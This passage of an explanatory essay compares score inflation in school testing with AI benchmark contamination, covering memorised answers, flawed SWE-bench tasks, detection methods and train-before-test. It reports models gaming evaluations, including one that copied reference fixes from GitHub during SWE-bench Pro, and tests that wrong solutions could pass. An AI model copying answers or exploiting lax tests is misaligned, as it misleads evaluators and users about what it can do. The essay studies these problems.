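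The gap may also have causes other than inflation. A state writes its test to match what its schools teach, so a real improvement in those lessons may raise state scores more than NAEP scores. Since 2015 the gap has been about 0.06 standard deviations in reading but only 0.03 to 0.04 in mathematics, possibly because some states test English more broadly than NAEP, which tests only reading. Because of such possibilities, Reardon and colleagues treat the 0.05 as a description of how the tests differ and don't attribute it to any one cause. Inflation probably accounts for some of it, but nobody yet knows how much.

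### Phelps's objections

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, accepts that score inflation is real and common but argues that cheating and lax security cause it, rather than high stakes. In the 1980s John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that every US state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. People called this the "Lake Wobegon effect", after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Phelps points out in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that all but one of the tests Cannell examined had no official consequences for pupils or teachers. Districts bought them from publishers and gave them without outside supervision. Teachers could look at the questions beforehand, reuse the same test for years and give pupils extra time.

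This explains the Lake Wobegon scores well, and it shows that scores can become inflated even when no law attaches high stakes to them. Administrators still cared about the results because they could present rising scores as evidence of their own success. That fits Campbell's law, which applies wherever people rely on a number. Some of the effect may have been harmless, since publishers were comparing pupils with an older national sample. If pupils had improved since then, every state could really be above the old average.

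Cheating also happens when the stakes are high. Thiessen and colleagues count more than 150 newspaper reports of US school staff artificially raising scores in the years after 2002, when a federal law introduced penalties for schools with poor results. Giving pupils the answers raises their scores without any learning, much as leaked answers can for an AI model. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, so cheating may explain some of those gains, including part of the eighth-grade trend that Jacob couldn't account for.

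But cheating can't easily explain all the evidence. Kentucky's teachers credited preparation and familiarity, and Jacob's fourth-grade results point to particular skills and formats. Tight security stops teachers from seeing the next test, but they can still learn from old ones. Texas wrote a new version of TAAS every year and published the old questions, and Klein and colleagues found that each version looked much like the last.

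Phelps, in *Dan Koretz’s Big Con*, also rejects the sampling principle for state tests based on official lists of what pupils should know. He says that test writers include at least one question for every item on the list, so the test covers the whole subject. That would rule out the 100-topic example, in which the test ignores 80 topics. But each item usually covers many possible questions. If the item is adding two-digit numbers, a test could include any of 8,100 sums, and one question samples only one of them.

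This hardly matters for addition, because a pupil who can do one sum can probably do most others. It matters more when the questions follow a pattern. Koretz describes a teacher who noticed that her state's questions about polygons always used regular polygons, which have equal sides and angles. She could prepare pupils for those questions without teaching them about irregular shapes. Phelps replies that competent test writers don't make such predictable choices. If he is right, good test writing can reduce score inflation, but he still accepts that predictable questions are a problem. In Education Week (2008), Koretz says that some of the most serious inflation researchers have found was in KIRIS, which was itself based on a list of standards.

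Phelps also criticises the assumption that tests with no consequences give reliable results. Pupils may not try very hard on them, for example. Klein and colleagues answer that low effort should be about the same every year, so it would lower NAEP scores without affecting how much they rise. That is plausible over four years, but they didn't measure effort. Low effort could explain the gap in white pupils' reading gains in Texas only if it lowered their NAEP scores by 0.18 standard deviations more in 1998 than in 1994. Texas pupils also made large gains on the NAEP mathematics test, which must have taken some effort.

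According to Haney, in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, the share of Texas students who passed all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2 to 43.3 percent between 1994 and 1997, while more students were passing TAAS. Low effort is a less likely explanation for this drop, since the results affected the students' own education. But the pass rate could have fallen even if nobody was less prepared, if a wider range of students began taking the college test. Toenjes and Dworkin (2002), in *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*, also dispute Haney's account and challenge the claim that the rise in tenth-grade pass rates was a sham.

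Phelps reviewed more than 800 studies and found that testing generally helps students learn. Scores can still be inflated when students learn more. In the 100-topic example, preparing for the test raised pupils' knowledge of the subject by 5 points and inflated their scores by another 45.

### Audit questions inside the test

In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building the check into the high-stakes test itself. Most questions would resemble those from earlier years, but a few audit questions would test the same skills in ways teachers could not have predicted. If earlier tests had always used regular polygons, for example, an audit question might use an irregular one.

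Pupils would answer both kinds of question on the same day and with the same reasons to try, which deals with the objection about effort. Every school would take part, so a state could look for score inflation in individual schools, which it can't do with NAEP. The check would be less useful for detecting cheating, because a teacher who had seen the whole test could give pupils the answers to the audit questions too.

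Audit questions may be harder for everyone, so a lower score on them doesn't prove inflation. Suppose pupils across a state average 70 percent on the ordinary questions and 60 percent on the audit questions. If one school scores 80 and 50, its gap is three times as large as the state's, and narrow preparation becomes a likely explanation. This comparison can't detect inflation that affects every school equally. To measure that, researchers would have to give both kinds of question to similar pupils who had not prepared for the test.

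In 2016 Koretz and colleagues reported three pilot studies of this method with New York State's mathematics tests. The results were promising, and differences in scores between the two kinds of question suggested inflation. But the method would take continual work to maintain, because teachers can prepare students for an audit question once it has appeared in a test.

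## How much of an AI benchmark score is memory of the answers?

Audit questions lose their value once teachers have seen them, and most AI benchmarks have a similar problem from the day they appear. Researchers usually publish the questions and answers so that others can check their results. Developers then train new models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include the benchmark. AI researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data.

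### How test questions get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways benchmark questions can get into a model's training data. A program that collects web pages for training may download the benchmark's own files, or a blog post, lecture notes or a worked solution about the same question. Benchmark questions can also accidentally end up in the example conversations that developers use in later training, and some developers may add them on purpose to raise their scores.

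The copies range from the exact question to a discussion that gives away the answer without sharing any of the question's wording. Developers try to remove them, mostly by searching for matching strings of words or characters, but this method can't find reworded questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much gets past these filters. They studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for passages close in meaning to benchmark questions, searching all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the earlier text. They then had a language model judge whether learning to solve the problem in each passage would be enough to solve the matching benchmark problem.

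By that standard, the data contained duplicates of 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single published filter would have removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates. The researchers also found exact copies of about half the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

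The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One of the problems asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. Programmers write such functions all the time, so any large collection of code will include one, as will many textbooks. If the score is meant to show that a model can write common functions, having seen them before is just learning. The overlap is a problem if people take the score as a sign that the model can devise new functions.

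### A simple model of leaked answers

Suppose a model answers a share c of the questions from memory, gets all of those right, and answers the rest with accuracy a. Its score is then

score = c + (1 − c)a

which means that

a = (score − c) / (1 − c)

If a model scores 80 percent and answered 30 percent of the questions correctly from memory, its accuracy on the remaining questions is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71 percent. The benchmark score overstates that accuracy by about 9 points.

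The overestimate equals c(1 − a), where c is the share of questions whose answers leaked and a is the share the model could solve without the leak, so weak models gain most. If 30 percent of the answers leaked, a model that could otherwise solve 20 percent of the questions gains 24 percentage points, while one that could solve 95 percent gains 1.5. Contamination can therefore hide much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

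The formula assumes that leaked questions are no easier than the others. But in Olmo's training data, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. If the model in the example could have solved 90 percent of the leaked questions without having seen them, it would have scored 77 percent on the whole benchmark with no leaks (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.71).

It also assumes that the model gets every leaked question right, but a model may not memorize something that appeared only once in its training data. If the model gets 90 percent of the leaked questions right, a is 76 percent instead of 71.

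More seriously, training on leaked questions can also raise a model's score on questions that didn't leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, whether the copies were exact or reworded. In that case a is inflated too, so the formula underestimates the effect of the leak.

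Training on MuSR didn't raise scores on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, so the model may have learned something specific to MuSR rather than how to reason better. But Olmo 3 got only 28 percent right on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24 percent, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement.

c is also hard to measure, because most developers keep their training data secret and a question can appear in the data without the model memorising it.

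### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the best evidence about contamination comes from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each starts from a real problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem.

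A program then runs two sets of tests on the resulting code. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that the rest of the project still works. The model is not given the tests, and its code has to pass all of them.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers per task. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in AI coding. By early 2026 the top score was 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were holding scores back.

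OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned.
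- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the project's programmers had dealt with at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had various other faults.

The figure of 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 often failed. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks are 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 percent, which the best models had nearly reached.

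Some models knew details that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model noted that Django's developers had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI traced this to knowledge of Django's release notes, so the model may not have seen the benchmark's answer. A programmer who had used version 4.1 might also have known about the parameter, but an equally good one who hadn't would have failed the tests.

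To look for direct recall, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its reference fix, the change that the project's own programmers had made. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the details from the other model, and OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models could recall some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI published examples but no count of how many tasks each model could recall, so its results don't provide a value for c.

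The audit found that memory raised scores, while faulty tests lowered them by rejecting correct work. The faulty tests also increased the advantage of memorization, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the unstated details the tests require.

Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what they can do.

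### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorisation on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 that April, it still noted beside the Pro score that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote to its scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

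OpenAI then audited Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1 percent) broken, while AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 (27.4 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation. The errors again went in both directions. Many tests rejected correct solutions, but in 9.4 percent of all tasks the engineers found that the main fault was tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

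Models can also look up answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. This is more like taking a phone into an exam than memorising the answers, and blocking internet access prevents it.

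Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks, and the team changed 391 tasks and dropped 89. When the engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who hadn't seen the original task or its fix had to solve the task using only the new text.

With no internet access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2 percent. Flaws in the benchmark had caused some of the earlier failures. Of the 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired, 18 had not been solved by any system before the repair, and 15 are now solved by all the leading systems.

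The models may still have memorised some fixes, because the fixes predate them. But when a score is near 100 percent, the formula gives a high success rate on the other tasks even if many answers were memorised. If Claude Opus 5 had answered half the tasks from memory, it must have solved 98.8 percent of the others, and if nine tenths, 94 percent. Unless it had memorised almost the whole benchmark, or the leaked tasks helped a great deal with the rest, it can do nearly all tasks of this kind well enough to pass the tests. However, the tests still have gaps. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), wrong solutions could pass on 23 of 100 repaired tasks.

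### Ways to detect memorised answers

Since outsiders can't search most training data, they have to look for signs of memory in what a model does.

Testers can check whether a model has seen a benchmark question by giving it the start and asking it to continue, or by removing a part and asking what was there. A model that reproduces an unusual sentence exactly has almost certainly seen it. But this method misses models that learned the answer from a paraphrase. It also doesn't show that memory affected the score, because a model that can recite a question may also be able to work out the answer.

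Testers can change the wording, names or numbers in a question without changing how to solve it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the problem reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the parts near the bug to look different but do the same thing.

| Model | Original tasks | Only the report reworded | Only the names changed | All four changes |
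|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the report made little difference, so a tester who tried only that might have concluded that memory hardly mattered. The score of a fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7 to 42.3 percent, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

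They had also measured recall directly. They gave each model a task's identification number and revealed the description piece by piece, to see whether it could add anything they hadn't told it. Each model could give details of the fix or the tests for more than 18 percent of the tasks. With c at 18 percent, the formula predicts that the three models in the table would score 32, 35 and 67 percent without memory, close to the 36, 36 and 67 percent the models scored after all four changes.

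Some of that agreement is probably luck. A model that remembers part of a fix may still fail the task. The changes also remove more than memory of the answers. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`, which would also slow down experienced programmers who know what a `QuerySet` is. In one task, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 but ended up with the same fix.

To check that the changes hadn't simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17 percent) with or without the changes. This suggests the changes didn't add difficulty, but the same proportional drop as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which a test this small could easily miss.

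To check whether a model has memorised the answer to a multiple-choice question, testers can replace the correct option with "none of the others". Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the others". A model that only loosely associates the question with its old answer may pick one of the cities. But a model that has memorised "Canberra" can rule out all three and choose the right option, so the method doesn't detect all rote recall. Replacing the answer can also make a question harder or even unfair. If the question asks for the best explanation of an event, removing that explanation may leave another that is good enough to be correct.

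A model can't have memorised questions written after its training ended, but it is difficult to make new questions as hard as the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 17 percent of the newer ones. Memory may explain part of that gap, but the newer tasks may also be harder. New questions can also leak into training data once people publish them. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a coding benchmark, DeepSWE, that is meant to limit this. Its 113 tasks were written from scratch, and their solutions were never added to the public projects.

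### Old and new results on school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems in school arithmetic. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, in the same style and of similar difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

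For GSM-Symbolic, researchers made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers. A problem in which Anna buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils might become one in which Omar buys 7 boxes of 8. All 25 models tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 variants come from 100 problems, so they provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 separate problems would. A score of 80 percent on the 100 originals has a standard error of 4 points, which makes a small drop hard to distinguish from chance.

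They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than GSM8K problems usually do. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight cases. Some models therefore probably lost marks because the arithmetic was harder, which has nothing to do with memory. However, a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the new analysis left out OpenAI's models.

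The strongest models of 2026 handle most such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes an experiment that made seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models mostly handled changes to wording and layout, and distracting information badly hurt only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

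*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes a harder test, which alters problems from a US high-school mathematics competition in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus. Models that anyone can download and run also became much less accurate, and some solved none of the problems that had been altered in certain ways.

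These large drops are weak evidence of memorised answers. All the models did fairly well when the researchers only substituted words. The downloadable models had the most trouble when the researchers distorted the text or turned it into a visual pattern, which makes a problem harder to read even for someone who can solve it.

### Three experiments on MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar combined several detection methods in a study of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared in March 2026.

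In the first experiment, the researchers searched the web for nine questions from each subject, 513 in all. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8 percent of the questions were contaminated. The rate for philosophy was 66.7 percent, but that is only six of nine questions.

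Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 points. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, a factor they took from earlier work. The formula for leaked answers also gives about 4 points if the models had memorised exactly the questions found on the web, but a web search can't show whether they had.

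In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. One version used different words, and the other described people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models averaged 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the reworded questions and 54.5 percent on the indirect ones. The drop from the originals to the indirect versions is 7.0 points, but the paper's results by subject give an average drop of 11.5 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

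The largest drops, almost 20 points each, were in law and ethics. Reddy and Karmakar take this as a sign of memorisation because they had found many philosophy questions online. But the humanities as a whole, which include philosophy and ethics, had the lowest contamination rate of their four categories. An indirect description also adds a step to the problem, since a law student who knows a case by name may not recognise it from an account of what happened. GPT-4o scored about the same on the indirect questions as on the originals.

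In the third experiment, the models had to restore missing parts of the 513 questions. In one task, the researchers told the model the correct answer and hid one of the wrong options. In the other, they hid the longest important word in the question. They counted a question as memorised if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the wrong option. On average, 72.5 percent of the questions counted as memorised.

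That figure is far too high as an estimate of memory. Reddy and Karmakar compare the results with picking words at random, but context makes most missing words much easier to guess. Anyone who knows some history can complete "In 1815 Napoleon lost the Battle of ___" without having seen the question. Restoring a wrong option word for word is better evidence of memory, and the models did this for 14.2 percent of the questions on average. Some of those may also have been guesses, since wrong options often follow an obvious pattern.

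DeepSeek-R1's results suggest a fault in the experiment. The model restored none of the missing words in 513 questions, while the other models restored at least half. In the second experiment, it got only 29 percent of the original questions right, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the ideas in MMLU but not the words. A simpler explanation is that their program didn't read its answers correctly, because even a model that had never seen MMLU should have guessed some of the words.

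The three experiments support the claim that many MMLU questions are online and that some models have seen some of them. They don't show how much seeing them raised any model's score.

### Does memory explain the progress?

Memory of the answers can account for part of a high score without accounting for most of it. After all four changes to SWE-bench Verified, the models Chen and colleagues tested kept 75 to 92 percent of their original scores. Some knowledge of the answers may still have helped the models after the changes, but the changes also took away the benefit of legitimate knowledge of the projects.

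Memory is an even less likely explanation for the rise on SWE-bench Pro, where the best score went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the models had become no better at programming, the later ones would have had to answer from memory about 74 percent of the tasks that the earlier best model failed (0.57 / 0.767). OpenAI found only occasional recall on Pro, and no case of a model recalling a complete fix. Copying from the internet may have contributed, but even the weaker systems did very well on the repaired version without internet access.

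If memorised questions were the main cause of high scores, benchmarks that keep their questions private should be able to distinguish between the top models for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones in whether they could still distinguish between the top models at the time. The study didn't measure how quickly benchmarks saturate, although people sometimes describe it as showing that private ones saturate just as fast.

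Akhtar and colleagues took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap. They turned the result, R, into an index:

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.7 or more counted as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The index depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the two scores are 90 and 86 percent. Treating it as if it had 20 questions gives a high saturation of about 0.86, while using all 400 gives a low one of about 0.05. When they switched to the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 percent stayed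 in the same one of the five saturation bands.

A bigger limitation is that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four had been saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The study therefore gives no reason to think that keeping questions private protects a benchmark for long, but it can't rule out a large benefit.

Even a reliable finding of no difference would have two possible explanations. Models may have become better at the skills that both kinds of benchmark test, which would be real progress. Or developers may have trained them on questions of the same type without seeing the private ones, much as Koretz's teacher could prepare her pupils for regular polygons without knowing which polygon would be on the test.

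## How far does a score depend on how a model was prepared and questioned?

Two models that know the same amount can get different scores, even if neither has seen the test questions. Suppose both have learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but only one has practised answering multiple-choice questions. When a tester lists four cities and asks for a letter, the other model may instead continue with a sentence about Australia, or answer A to every question. It loses marks because the format is unfamiliar, much as a pupil can with a new kind of answer sheet.

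Training on the test task means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses, though not necessarily on its actual questions. Unlike contamination, this breaks no rule. Developers want their models to answer questions, so they have good reason to include questions and answers in the training data. Some also try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores, which can favour text that resembles the test even if nobody set out to include any.

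### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much of the apparent progress in language models came from such practice. They tested 56 base models, which have had general training on text but no later training to follow instructions. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report adding instructions and answers to the general training data.

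Newer models might score higher simply because developers spent more computing power on them. The researchers therefore estimated each model's training compute, C, as 6 × the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) × the number of tokens (the word fragments it trained on). They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems.

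Next the researchers fine-tuned every model, that is, trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

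The researchers also produced the gap on purpose by fine-tuning some of the older models. The fine-tuned versions scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning, which is slightly more than the newer models' lead. When both groups got the same further training, the difference disappeared again.

Leaked answers could also have produced the original gap. To separate the two explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used ARC, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending for a scenario. Testers usually score both with a "cloze" method. They give the model only the question and calculate how probable the model makes each answer as the next piece of text. In the Australian example, the model passes if it gives "Canberra" a higher probability than the other cities, so it doesn't have to match answers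 to letters. The researchers tested the models this way and then again with lettered options, as in MMLU.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap with lettered options | Gap with lettered options after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

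The questions were the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both. But the newer models were ahead only when they had to choose a letter. A leak could have contributed, for instance if models had seen copies with the letters attached, but practice with the format is a much simpler explanation for why the same pattern appeared on three benchmarks. That explanation also means the usual MMLU score combines what a model knows with how well it handles multiple-choice questions.

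The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. The older models were trained on six hundred thousand mathematics problems, so many that they probably learned some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the newer models really were better at arithmetic when they came out, because they had already been trained on similar material.

The study also compares models at equal compute, so its results don't count against the progress that came from using more compute. Newer models can also be more useful for the same compute. Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but is almost nine times as large and so costs much more to run.

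Leading models have probably all had plenty of practice with multiple-choice questions, and developers now train them on the kinds of tasks found in newer benchmarks. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how the developers of a model called 801-30B-A3B turned 220,000 code changes from real software projects into tasks with automatic tests, much like those in SWE-bench. They had AI agents attempt the tasks and included 1.1 million records of these attempts, over 100 billion tokens, in the model's general training.

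With only light fine-tuning afterwards, the model averaged higher on four agent benchmarks than rivals that had their companies' full training. The developers did many other things differently, so the practice may not be the reason. Many people also want such a model to fix real code, so it is hard to separate preparing for the test from learning.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest letting all language models practise for a test, since testers can't reliably detect or prevent practice. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, held at an altitude of 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. By their account, the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

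Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, 1,464 times in all, making five passes through up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions. They used a second set of questions to choose the best version of each model and a third set to test it.

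They then used a measure called Kendall's τ to check whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

The extra training raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 24 percent of model pairs in opposite orders before the training and about 12 percent after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55 before the training, compared with 0.84 after it.

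*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) reports evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning created this agreement by making the models more alike. Among base models, a ranking by how well each model predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning agreed at 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The agreement was weaker, at 0.51, for models already trained to follow instructions.

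Benchmarks would probably agree less about today's leading models than the figure of 0.76 suggests. The largest of the 61 models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and models that different are easy to rank consistently. The range of sizes can't explain the improvement from 0.52 without training to 0.76, since both figures come from the same models. But the researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning went wrong, for example by failing to help more than a fifth of the models, so the result applies only to benchmarks on which the method works.

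### The model that people actually use

If the next race is also in Mexico City, a coach should pick the runner who has already trained at altitude. Similarly, people who use a model as released benefit from all the preparation its developer gave it, so a ranking that removes the effect of that preparation may lead them to choose the wrong model.

In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) argue that no benchmark exactly matches what a user wants to do, so users depend on rankings carrying over from one task to another. Rankings from direct testing carry over poorly, even between benchmarks for the same skill. They add that people who build products usually adapt a model to their own task, so its score before adaptation is irrelevant.

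Both answers can be right about the same two models. The first suits anybody choosing a model for general use. The second applies to a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own legal documents, but not to the many people who just open a chatbot and type a question. The published version of the paper accepts that direct testing is still useful for judging models that are ready to use. In his own account, Zhang says that direct leaderboards show which model works best immediately, while train-before-test shows which adapts best to new data.

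Preparing models equally is also difficult. Many benchmarks come without training questions, and some companies don't easily allow others to fine-tune their models. The choice of training data can affect scores too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. In another test, fine-tuning made an evaluation cost 32 times as much.

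### Prompts, tools and reasoning budgets

Testers also affect the score through elicitation, which means the prompts, examples, tools and extra training they use to get a model to show what it can do. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a 2024 study of 11 models in which reordering the answer options in a benchmark like MMLU could change performance. Small models, for instance, tend to favour option A, so they do better when A is the right answer more often.

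The developers of 801-30B-A3B tested it by scoring the probability of each answer, by giving it a few solved examples before the question, and by asking the question with no examples. Scores on the same benchmark could differ greatly between these methods. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the highest-scoring method changed during training. They used the highest score on each benchmark because they wanted to know what the model could do, not how well it suited one format.

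This is sensible, but it favours lucky results. If three methods were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 2 points, the highest of the three would be about 1.7 points too high on average. A developer who tries thirty prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's will give its own model a larger unfair advantage.

Scores for models that act as agents depend on even more choices. These models work inside a harness, software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. *No Second Run* notes that the same model can behave differently in different harnesses. Access to a single tool can also greatly affect a score. On one group of SWE-bench Pro tasks, a model lost about a third of its successes after testers blocked GitHub.

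Companies often leave out these details. Marie points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that the coding scores companies published in early September would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better than OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubts that ranking because the companies reported little about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling. Sampling is how a program chooses among a model's possible outputs, including how many attempts the model gets.

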